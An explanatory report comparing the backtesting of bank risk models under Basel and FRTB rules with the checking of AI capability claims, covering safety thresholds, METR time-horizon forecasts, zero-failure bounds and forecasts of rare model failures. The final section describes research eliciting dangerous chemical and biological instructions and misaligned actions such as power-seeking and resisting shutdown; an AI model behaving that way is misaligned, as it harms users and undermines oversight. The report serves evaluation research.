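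A desk in the red zone must produce green results and meet its exception limits over the past 12 months before it can use its model again. In a rare crisis that affects several banks, supervisors may let desks with poor results keep using their models if the desks update them as quickly as practicable.

### The position in December 2026

The Basel Committee cannot make law, so each jurisdiction decides when and how to apply the Committee's standards. Canada and Japan already base capital requirements on the new framework, but the US, the UK and the EU have yet to do so, almost eleven years after the Committee adopted it.

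| | Start of the new rules | P&L attribution test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US | Proposed in March 2026; final vote expected in December | Part of the proposed quarterly desk tests |
| UK | 2027 for the standardised approach, 2028 for models | Monitoring only for three years, under a June 2026 proposal |
| EU | 1 January 2027 | Monitoring only until the end of 2029, under temporary relief |

US agencies first proposed the new rules in 2023. They issued a new version on 19 March 2026 after what the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls "significant backlash". The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) explains that expected shortfall would replace VaR because it "better accounts for tail risk". The rules would cover the largest banks and any others whose trading activity is more than $5 billion or at least 10% of total assets.

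Under the proposal, the standardised approach would become the default. A bank could use a model for a trading desk only if the desk had supervisory approval and passed quarterly tests, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). Comments on the proposal closed on 18 June. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the central bank should vote on the final rules that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026). The proposal was therefore not yet final in early December, and the VaR rule that raised JPMorganChase's multiplier in 2025 still applied.

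The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) delayed its rules for market risk models to 2028 to align with other jurisdictions, according to MLex's *UK prudential watchdog sets out plans for market risk internal model approach* (2026). In June 2026, the PRA proposed changes to those rules. FIN.'s *PRA consults on final Basel 3.1 element* reports that the PRA wants to monitor results of the P&L attribution test for three years instead of one before they can affect capital, and to use that time to check whether the limits are set correctly. The PRA also proposed letting banks model more risks with limited trading data.

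The EU has postponed its start date twice, from 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027, and cannot legally postpone it again. Instead, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), adopted on 4 June, softens the rules for three years. A desk that fails the P&L attribution test can keep its model, because recent failures "may not necessarily be linked to model deficiencies", but the exception limits for desks still apply.

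The same regulation makes it easier to treat a risk factor as modellable. Two real prices a year are enough, but the bank must assume that a factor with few prices takes longer to sell or hedge. The assumed period is 250 days divided by the number of prices, rounded up to a standard length. For example, five prices give 50 days, which is rounded up to 60.

The most important relief is a multiplier separate from the traffic-light multiplier. If the new rules raise a bank's capital requirement, the bank may use this multiplier to reduce it to what the old rules would have required. A bank that needs €140 million under the new rules and €100 million under the old ones can use a multiplier of about 0.71, which it recalculates every three months. If a bank used a VaR model under the old rules, its VaR and exceptions could therefore affect its capital until the end of 2029.

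The European Parliament and the Council had three months to object, extendable by three more, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026). In August, the European Banking Authority issued a no-action letter on applying the new boundary between the trading and banking books, described in A&O Shearman's *EBA no-action letter and technical considerations to support implementation* (2026).

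The Commission is already working on permanent rules to follow the temporary relief because it wants equal competition with US banks, according to Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*. Participants at an October workshop discussed changes to the P&L attribution test, and the European Banking Authority could publish recommendations before the end of the year (Wilkes (2026), in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*). In the latest report, from 3 December, Wilkes (2026) writes that the Commission will probably drop a discount on the standardised approach from the permanent rules (*EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*). Dealers want the rules to recognise more diversification between asset classes.

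The Basel Committee's own text still included the same binding desk tests in late August 2026. The national versions may yet converge. In April, David Bailey of the Bank of England said he expected a global consensus on the rules for models (Devasabai, 2026, *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*).

### How many banks still want models

Many large US and European banks still use VaR models because the old rules remain in force there. The European Commission describes the worldwide use of models under the new rules as "very limited" so far, without giving a number. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which both had many exceptions during the financial crisis, have chosen the standardised approach. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that both banks think their regulators could still follow the softer US rules.

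The industry complains mainly that models cost too much to run for the capital they save. A bank must run desk-level tests, collect real prices for thousands of risk factors and hold extra capital where prices are scarce. It may then lose approval to use a model because of random discrepancies between two computer systems. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which represents derivatives dealers and other market participants, has warned that proposed US rules could "choke off the use of internal models altogether", according to Mondo Visione.

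ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) calls the March 2026 proposal "a constructive step forward" and estimates its effect from data supplied by the eight largest US banks. Those banks' market-risk capital would rise by about 89% if they used the standardised approach for everything, and by about 30% if they kept models where they currently have approval. Using models would therefore cut the new requirement by roughly 31%. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* gives a smaller increase, about 20% in market risk-weighted assets. ISDA's members would benefit from lower requirements, so its figures need some caution, but the gap between the standardised approach and models is large enough that models would still be worthwhile for some desks.

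However, a good model can affect only part of the requirement. ISDA attributes about 51% of market-risk capital under the new rules to the risk that issuers of bonds and shares default, and the US proposal doesn't allow models for that part. Among other changes, ISDA wants simpler treatment of some non-modellable risk factors and suggests raising the base multiplier from 1.50 to 1.57 in return. If all its recommendations were adopted, the estimated increase for banks that keep models would fall from 30% to zero.

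Supervisors deliberately raised the standard for models because of what happened when they relied on them more heavily. At two of the US banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied, VaR during the financial crisis was too low for even the maximum multiplier to make up the difference. Supervisors can also now move a single desk to the standardised approach, which the Federal Reserve calls a "credible fallback". That is a more usable threat than withdrawing a whole bank's model, which was so drastic that they would hesitate to do it. US agencies have gone further for credit risk and operational risk, where they would no longer allow models at all.

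Supervisors need to know whether a risk model leaves out important risks, and the P&L attribution test can show this much sooner than a count of rare exceptions because it uses daily P&L. But under the limits of 0.80 and 0.09, a model that understates every loss by a quarter can pass, and one that describes a well-hedged desk adequately can fail. Britain's plan to collect three years of results before using the test to set capital seems sensible.

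Softer rules may not lead banks to bring back many models. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, reports that the EU's temporary relief has done little to encourage their use. This is to be expected, because the relief scales a bank's requirement back to its old level even if the bank uses the standardised approach. The US proposal gives banks stronger reasons to use models than the British rules do, because of the combined effect of many small differences, according to Wilkes (2026), in *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*. Even so, risk managers expect US-style reforms to increase model use only slightly, and only on certain desks (Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

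Moving to the standardised approach also removes the backtesting check that began in 1996. The supervisor's formula gives a capital requirement but no daily loss forecast, so there are no exceptions to count. If the formula requires too little capital for a desk's positions, neither the desk's exception limits nor the bank-wide multiplier will correct it.

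## Bank models with too few outcomes to backtest

Banks also use models whose forecasts can be checked against almost no outcomes. Some estimate losses from borrowers who default. Others estimate operational risk, the risk of losses from fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and similar events. The usual standard for both is a one-year loss at the 99.9% level, which a bank with an accurate model should exceed on average once in a thousand years.

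### A loss once in a thousand years

An accurate model of this kind would need 2,500 years to average the 2.5 exceptions that an accurate one-day VaR model has in one.

Suppose a supervisor thinks a model is equally likely to have 99.9% coverage or only 99%. The accurate model has a 98% chance of going 20 years without an exception, and the inaccurate one has an 82% chance. Twenty years without an exception therefore raise the probability that the model is accurate from 50% to only 55%. One exception in those 20 years would instead lower it to 11%. The record can provide strong evidence only against the model, and only after a disastrous loss.

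Pooling results from different banks doesn't solve this. Twenty years of results from 17 banks give 340 yearly outcomes, and accurate models would average only a third of an exception across all of them. The outcomes also aren't independent, because one recession can hit all 17 banks.

JPMorganChase uses a model of this kind to calculate its incremental risk charge, which covers trading-book losses on bonds and other debt positions when issuers default or their credit ratings change. In the second quarter of 2026, the bank estimated the one-year 99.9% loss at $614 million on average, with weekly figures between $443 million and $866 million. Its capital requirement is that average, with no multiplier, and is almost as large as its VaR charge. If the bank lowered its estimate by 20%, the requirement would fall by $123 million, and backtesting exceptions would not raise it again.

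The weekly figures don't provide 52 tests a year, because each covers a full year and overlaps almost entirely with the next. The model also assumes that the bank keeps its level of risk constant by replacing positions whose credit quality has changed. Traders don't do this, so even after a year the bank's result would not be the outcome the model forecast.

The Basel Committee conceded this when it designed the charge, writing in a 2009 consultation draft, *Guidelines for computing capital for incremental risk in the trading book*, that robust backtesting at this level "will not be possible". It wanted the charge anyway because large banks had just lost heavily on downgrades, wider credit spreads and illiquid markets, and the ten-day 99% VaR had missed most of those losses. The Committee partly blamed backtesting, because the emphasis on daily results let banks use short data samples, which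 can understate risk after a calm period.

The Basel Committee repeats the concession in its current rules for the default risk charge, which succeeded this one. Banks must rely more on indirect methods such as stress tests and on checks of how much the result changes when an assumption changes. These tests must include events worse than any in the historical record. Each bank agrees on the exact list of checks with its supervisors.

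### Checking the default rates

A bank can at least check some of a credit model's inputs. It sorts borrowers into grades, gives each grade a probability of default and counts the defaults a year later. For a grade of 1,000 borrowers with a 1% probability, it should expect ten. If defaults were independent, 16 or more would occur in about one year in 20. If the true default rate were 2%, a supervisor who used 16 as the cut-off would catch the error in about 84% of years.

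But defaults are not independent, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once. The standard Basel credit model represents this with a correlation between the values of borrowers' assets. With a correlation of 12%, the cut-off that an accurate model reaches in one year in 20 rises from 16 defaults to about 31. The bank with the 2% default rate would then reach the cut-off in only about one year in five.

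The average default rate also leaves the extreme loss largely undetermined. If the average is 1%, about 9% of borrowers would default in the worst year in a thousand with a correlation of 12%, and about 18% with a correlation of 24%. A bank could therefore estimate its default rates perfectly and still underestimate by half the loss that sets its capital.

For ordinary loans, the Basel rules deal with the shortage of outcomes by having banks estimate default probabilities, which they can compare with experience, while the Basel Committee sets the correlations in a formula. In the trading book, banks estimate the correlations themselves. The current rules allow them to use only share prices or credit spreads, and require at least ten years of data, including a period of stress. Both change daily, so banks have plenty of data, but they must assume that these movements show how often companies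 will fail together.

### An upper bound from no defaults

Some portfolios, such as loans to governments, banks or a few large projects, have no recorded defaults. Estimating their default probability as zero would be absurd. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed using the highest default probability that is still reasonably consistent with the record.

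In their example, a bank has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, and none defaults in a year. They assume only that the bank has ranked the grades correctly. Grade A can then be no riskier than grade C, so the most cautious assumption for A is that all 800 borrowers have the same default probability p. If defaults are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

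p = 1 − 0.05^(1/800) = 0.37%

For grade C, the bank can use only that grade's 300 borrowers, since C may be riskier than the others. The bound rises to 0.99%.

Pluto and Tasche then add the 12% correlation. A year without defaults is now weaker evidence, since it may just have been a good year for the economy. The bounds for grade A vary widely:

| Record without defaults | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
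| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year, independent defaults | 0.09% | 0.37% | 0.86% |
| One year, correlated defaults | 0.15% | 1.31% | 5.29% |
| Five years, correlated defaults | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.55% |

The same year without defaults can support any figure from 0.09% to 5.29%, depending on the correlation and the confidence level. Pluto and Tasche favour moderate confidence levels but leave the choice open, and suggest that supervisors might set one for all banks. Grigutis (2023), in *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, describes the method as widely used. This is understandable, because the method gives a bank a cautious number without requiring data the bank doesn't have.

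However, the method achieves little as a backtest, as Pluto and Tasche acknowledge. A bank's own estimate would normally be far below the upper bound, so the estimate would pass. If a bank estimated a default rate of 0.05% for these 800 borrowers and the true rate was 0.30%, the bank would still see no defaults in 9% of years, even if defaults were independent.

The bound is even less useful for the 99.9% loss. After twenty years without an exception, the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of one is 13.9%, while the chance would be 0.1% if the model were correct. The same arithmetic limits what anyone can conclude from a test in which an AI system shows no failures.

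### Many banks, one portfolio

When outcomes can't show which model is right, supervisors can still measure how much the models disagree. The Basel Committee reused the method of its 1994 test and gave many banks the same hypothetical positions. Fifteen banks took part in the first new exercise, described in the Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk*. Another followed in June 2013, with 17 banks from nine countries and more complex positions. Teams of supervisors then visited six of the banks to find out why their results differed.

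The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) gives the capital that each bank's models would have required for two broad portfolios:

| Portfolio | Lowest | Average | Highest | Standard deviation as share of average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simpler positions | €8.6 million | €13.2 million | €18.5 million | 24% |
| All positions | €6.3 million | €14.3 million | €19.7 million | 26% |

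One bank would therefore have needed three times as much capital as another for the same positions. Differences in supervisors' multipliers explain little of this, because the spread was slightly wider, at 26% and 30%, with every multiplier set to three.

The models for incremental risk disagreed only slightly more than those for VaR. Their main differences came from assumptions about default probabilities and correlations, and from how banks modelled rating changes. The banks also differed greatly in how much credit they gave for diversification. If the separate charges for the positions added up to €100, one bank's model would have required €69 for the whole portfolio and another's only €21.

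The Committee suspected that the extreme 99.9% level explained the differences between banks. It had the banks recalculate incremental risk for the largest portfolio at the lower level used for VaR, but this made no material difference. Banks' figures may therefore differ almost as much when supervisors can backtest the models as when they can't. This is plausible because a year of daily results is consistent with quite different VaR figures, especially among cautious banks.

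The exercise couldn't show which bank was right, and the Committee didn't try to judge. It proposed narrowing the banks' choices, for example by fixing the data period and no longer having banks model rating changes, which had caused most of the disagreement over incremental risk. It didn't want complete agreement, because banks with identical models might all sell at the same time.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) repeats this kind of comparison every year. Its 2024 market-risk exercise covered 43 banks from 13 countries, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA 2024 reports* (2025). The EBA (2025) reported that market-risk results had moved closer together, while credit-risk results varied about as much as before. In June 2026 it published the next round, which again showed more consistency, with variation remaining in some areas (Structured Retail Products, *EBA flags stronger alignment in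 EU banks risk models in 2025 benchmarking*).

Supervisors use the results to find outliers and question them. A bank that expects questions about an unusual figure has a reason to move it towards the average, even if the original figure was better. Some of the convergence may therefore reflect banks' caution about standing out.

### Independent validation

Another substitute is review by people who did not build the model. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who had no stake in the model but enough influence to get it changed. Reviewers were to examine the model's theory and assumptions, monitor how the bank used it, and compare its forecasts with outcomes.

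SR 11-7 also required that, when a model had too little data for the last step, senior managers know this when they used its results. They could then adjust the figures, restrict the model's use or rely on other models as well. The supervisors considered validation especially important in good times, when risk estimates tend to become too optimistic and the data contain little stress.

How well this works depends on the reviewers. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the Chief Investment Office's faulty VaR model less than a year after the guidance appeared, even though they had daily outcomes to check it against. A reviewer who objects to an assumption in a 99.9% model can rarely point to a loss that proves the objection right.

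On 17 April 2026, US agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They kept effective challenge and the same three kinds of review, but expect the guidance to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it but can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

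The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic like that found in spreadsheets. The 2012 VaR model would still count as a model, even though its error was in a spreadsheet formula, but a similar formula outside a model might not get the same review. The agencies also left out generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly. Banks must decide for themselves what controls these systems need.

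### Floors under the models

A floor on a model's estimates limits the harm from a bad model without anyone having to show that the model is bad. The Basel Committee doesn't allow a default probability below 0.03% in the default risk charge, however safe the borrower seems. Most banks couldn't come close to verifying a probability that low. To show with 95% confidence that the true probability is no higher than 0.03%, a bank would need about 10,000 independent borrower-years without a default.

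A floor can also apply to a model's final result. JPMorganChase uses a separate 99.9% model for correlation trading, which involves contracts on the combined defaults of many companies. The capital for these positions can't fall below 8% of a charge calculated under the standardised approach. In the 2013 exercise, this floor set the requirement in four of 68 test cases, but four of the ten participating banks said it set the requirement for their real positions.

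However, the charge used to set the floor varied more between banks than any of the models did, because some of its inputs came from the banks' own credit models. The Committee concluded that such floors may not reduce variation. It later stopped allowing banks to use models for these positions.

The Basel reforms of December 2017 added a much broader floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. If its models produce $600 billion and the standardised approaches $1,000 billion, the bank must report $725 billion. US rules are already stricter, because the largest banks must calculate their capital ratios both ways and are held to the lower one. These rules protect against models that underestimate risk, but they also remove much of the reward for building a good one.

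### The end of operational risk models

The 2017 reforms went furthest with operational risk. The Basel II rules of 2004 had let a bank, with its supervisor's approval, estimate its own one-year 99.9% loss under the advanced measurement approach. Banks combined their own loss records with losses at other banks and experts' scenarios of what might go wrong.

A simple example shows how little those records could settle. Suppose a bank has ten losses above €1 million a year, and the chance that one of them exceeds €x million is x^−α. The smaller α is, the more common very large losses are. In a thousand years, the bank would have 10,000 such losses, so the loss it should exceed once in that time is

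10,000^(1/α) million euros

If α is 1.5, this is €464 million. But the bank has to estimate α, and the 100 losses in its ten years of records give a standard error of about 0.15. With α at 1.65, the result falls to €266 million, and with α at 1.35 it rises to €918 million. The bank can't reliably distinguish these cases from its records, so two competent teams could calculate very different capital requirements from much the same data.

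In March 2016, the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing banks' operational risk models. It argued that the models were too complex and that banks' methods varied too much for anyone to compare the results. When it published the final reforms in December 2017, it added that capital for operational risk had been too low to cover some banks' losses, and that misconduct and poor controls were hard to model.

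Those losses matter because they can be evidence against a 99.9% model, even though backtesting can hardly confirm one. If several banks' losses exceed their 99.9% figures within a decade, the figures were probably too low. But the losses are imperfect evidence about models, since some of the banks used standard formulas instead.

The replacement formula sets required capital at 12% to 18% of an indicator of the bank's income and business volume, with the higher rates applying only to the upper portions of the indicator. It then adjusts the result for the bank's average yearly losses over ten years, though national supervisors may leave out this adjustment. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion has a requirement of €270 million before the adjustment. If its losses averaged €18 million a year, the requirement stays at €270 million. If they averaged €36 million, it rises to about €335 million.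 Bad outcomes raise the capital requirement, as they do under the traffic-light rule, but the bank no longer has to forecast anything.

The US has not yet made the change. JPMorganChase's modelled operational risk accounted for $460 billion of risk-weighted assets in June 2026. At 8%, that is about $37 billion of capital, more than four times the requirement for all of its market risk.

The US proposal of March 2026, which was not yet final in early December, would end this. The Federal Reserve would set the charge by business volume, with reductions for activities such as investment management that have had lower operational losses. The proposal would also end the use of models for credit risk. Capital for a mortgage would depend on the size of the loan relative to the property's value, and capital for a company loan would depend on the company's assessed creditworthiness. JPMorganChase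 estimates that the proposal would raise its required common equity by about 6%.

### Were the models withdrawn because nobody could check them?

The official reasons put less weight on testing than one might expect. In the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin on the US proposal, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency lists better measurement of risk, less complexity and more consistency between banks among its aims. It doesn't mention backtesting. Comparing the models that supervisors kept with those they withdrew gives a better test of the explanation:

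| What the model estimates | What outcomes can check | Basel reforms | US proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trading losses from price moves | Daily loss forecasts | Kept, with new tests | Kept |
| Issuer defaults in the trading book | Default rates, but not the 99.9% loss | Kept | Withdrawn |
| Loans to households | Plentiful default data, but not the 99.9% loss | Kept | Withdrawn |
| Loans to banks and large companies | Few defaults | Restricted | Withdrawn |
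| Operational risk | Mostly smaller losses | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |

The pattern fits fairly well. Both sets of rules keep the one model with daily outcomes and withdraw the one whose extreme losses are hardest to estimate. The Basel Committee also restricted credit models mainly where defaults are rare. It no longer lets banks estimate how much they would lose when a bank or large company defaults. In the trading book, US agencies would keep models for price moves but not for defaults, a split very close to the one between what supervisors can and can't backtest.

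Complexity explains the pattern less well. Models of trading losses are at least as complex as many credit models, and the new rules have made them more so. Variation alone doesn't explain it. In 2013, VaR figures varied nearly as much as incremental risk figures, yet for VaR the Committee narrowed the banks' choices and added tests.

But untestability can't fully explain why regulators withdraw models. The Basel Committee still allows the default risk model, although it says in the same rules that nobody can backtest it. The US proposal would also withdraw models for credit cards and mortgages, where banks see thousands of defaults a year and regulators supply the formula for the extreme loss. Simplicity and consistency better explain that part of the proposal, especially since the largest US banks now have to calculate everything twice.

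The most plausible explanation is that scarce outcomes made disagreement much harder to tolerate. If two banks report very different VaR figures for similar positions, the supervisor can eventually tell from their exceptions whether the lower figure is too low. But the supervisor has only the banks' arguments to go on when they disagree about the size of a once-in-a-thousand-year fraud, and the bank with the lower figure needs less capital in the meantime.

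## Which AI capability claims ever meet an outcome

Developers of the most advanced AI models, like banks that use 99.9% models, must judge the risk of a disaster that may never happen. Developers and outside evaluators express their judgements as capability claims, statements that a model can or cannot do a specified thing. Some of these claims will never have an outcome to check them against, but others do, and a developer could check one kind more precisely than a supervisor can check VaR.

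### Duties attached to capability thresholds

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks in which they promise to take extra precautions when a model reaches a capability threshold, such as blocking dangerous requests or protecting the model's files from theft. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry to a model that can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with basic relevant training, and assistance is counterfactual if it goes beyond what the novice could get from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to release such a model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

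The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code must define risk tiers for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, based largely on what a model can do. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and it may give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. These estimates are the part of the code most like a VaR forecast, because they can be checked once the dates arrive.

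Before the public has used a model, its developer has to decide whether it has reached a capability threshold, and often can't tell. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological and similar weapons. The burden of proof was therefore on the party that wants lighter treatment, as it is under the Basel Committee's rule for banks in the yellow zone.

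### Four conditions for a backtest

The VaR backtest depends on four conditions that a typical capability claim doesn't meet:

| Condition | Daily VaR | Typical capability claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dated, numerical forecast | A 1% chance of losing more than $2.4 million tomorrow | "The model gives novices no meaningful help" |
| An outcome the forecaster does not control | Mostly market prices | Mostly the developer's own tests |
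| Many nearly independent repetitions | 250 days a year | One decision for each model |
| An object that stays the same | The same risk model for months or years | New models, tools and safeguards several times a year |

Banks don't meet the conditions perfectly either. They estimate some prices themselves, exceptions cluster, and a bank can replace its model partway through a 250-day window. The exception count is still informative because each condition roughly holds.

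Evaluators can easily overestimate how independent their tests of an AI model are. They can run the same model 1,000 times in an afternoon, but if all the prompts are similar, a fault may appear in nearly every run or in none. The 1,000 runs may then contain little more information than a few dozen independent ones, much as 1,000 loans contain less information when one recession can hit all the borrowers.

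### Forecasts of progress

Forecasts of what future models will be able to do often include dates and numbers. The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It tracks the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors (2025) put the best models' horizon at around 50 minutes in March 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

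If the horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles 2.9 times in the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, growing by a factor of 7.2. That projects a horizon of six hours from a starting point of 50 minutes, or about seven hours from a round hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours, so the projection was too low by a factor of about four. Growing from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months requires the horizon to double every four months.

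METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. That revision alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The November figure comes from even newer and harder tasks.

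The human task times are also uncertain. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most human times in the November set are estimates too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 leaves almost 12, so the seven-hour projection would still be too low.

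A harder problem is deciding which forecast to score. The March 2025 paper mentioned that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, and by January 2026 METR was publishing three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend began. Claude Opus 4.5 then had a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending it by the 295 days to METR's November report gives three very different answers:

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Projected horizon on 20 November 2026 |
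| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 25 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 54 hours |

The middle projection looks very accurate, but choosing it in December would be like letting a bank set its VaR after seeing the day's losses. The starting point, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, had a 95% range of 170 to 729 minutes, so the projected 25 hours could be anywhere from 14 to 58.

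Equal proportional increases in task length may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. The tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold jump from 30 minutes to five hours. A trend fitted partly to the easier range may not continue at the same rate beyond it.

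Forecasts have also been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled finding reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR's estimate of its horizon at the time was 138 minutes.

People sometimes disagree about whether a forecast was too high or too low even after its date has passed. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised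 by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

Eleven days later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the same scenario with the length of real research tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's figure was too high by a factor of more than 100. Estimates based on METR's chart were also 33 to 41 times higher than the companies' own figures.

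Both comparisons may be right, because one concerns the speed of research and the other the length of tasks that a model can do alone in a messy workplace. Models also do better on checkable tasks than on some of the other work AI researchers do. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster who wants a backtest therefore has to name the measure as well as the date.

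The Forecasting Research Institute named a specific measure for a forecast in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with outstanding forecasting records, mostly in the first weeks of 2025. One question was when an AI model would match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about solving practical laboratory problems. Most experts expected this only after 2030, but testers concluded that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

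This was a clear miss on a question that someone else had set beforehand, but it was only one outcome. The 68 forecasts don't count as 68 separate tests, because they all concerned the same event and the forecasters knew much the same facts.

### Zero failures and the 3/n bound

Some capability claims concern rates, for example how often a model gives dangerous instructions despite its training to refuse. An evaluator usually tests this by sending a model n prompts and counting failures. If there are none, the method that gave an upper bound of 0.37% for 800 borrowers without a default also gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate p:

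(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. The bound is rather weak when a model has many users:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the same problem for software that controls aircraft and other dangerous machinery. Some aircraft systems must fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They showed that if engineers start with no real knowledge of a program's reliability and it then runs for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Similarly, if every failure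 rate seems equally likely at the start, a model that passes 1,000 prompts has a 50% chance of passing the next 1,000 and a 10% chance of passing the next 9,000.

More confidence than this has to come from other evidence, such as an understanding of how the system works. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such knowledge could usually justify the extreme figures people wanted. Their calculation also requires tests that resemble real use, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply to kinds of prompts the evaluator didn't think to try.

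### Forecasting rare behaviour

An evaluator can learn more from each prompt by having the model answer it many times. If the model refuses a prompt 999 times in 1,000, a single trial will almost always miss the one failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a prompt's failure rate its elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures that a small test would miss.

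They rank the test prompts by elicitation probability and look at the ten highest. In many cases, the highest probability rises regularly with the number of prompts, with −ln(p) shrinking by the same proportion whenever that number grows tenfold. In a hypothetical case where the proportion is three-quarters, the first two rows might come from a test and the last two from the forecast:

| Number of prompts | −ln(p) | Highest elicitation probability |
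| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.05% |

If the same pattern holds for the less risky prompts, and the model answers each prompt once, a test with 1,000 prompts has only about a 0.5% chance of producing any failures. With 100,000 prompts, the chance is slightly better than even. An evaluator who only counted failures in the smaller test would almost certainly report zero and have no warning of the risk at the larger scale.

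Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test requests.

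A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the true figure were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the researchers correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time.

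The researchers also tried the method on misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, using multiple-choice questions and 100,000 sets of background instructions. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average. They warn that a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

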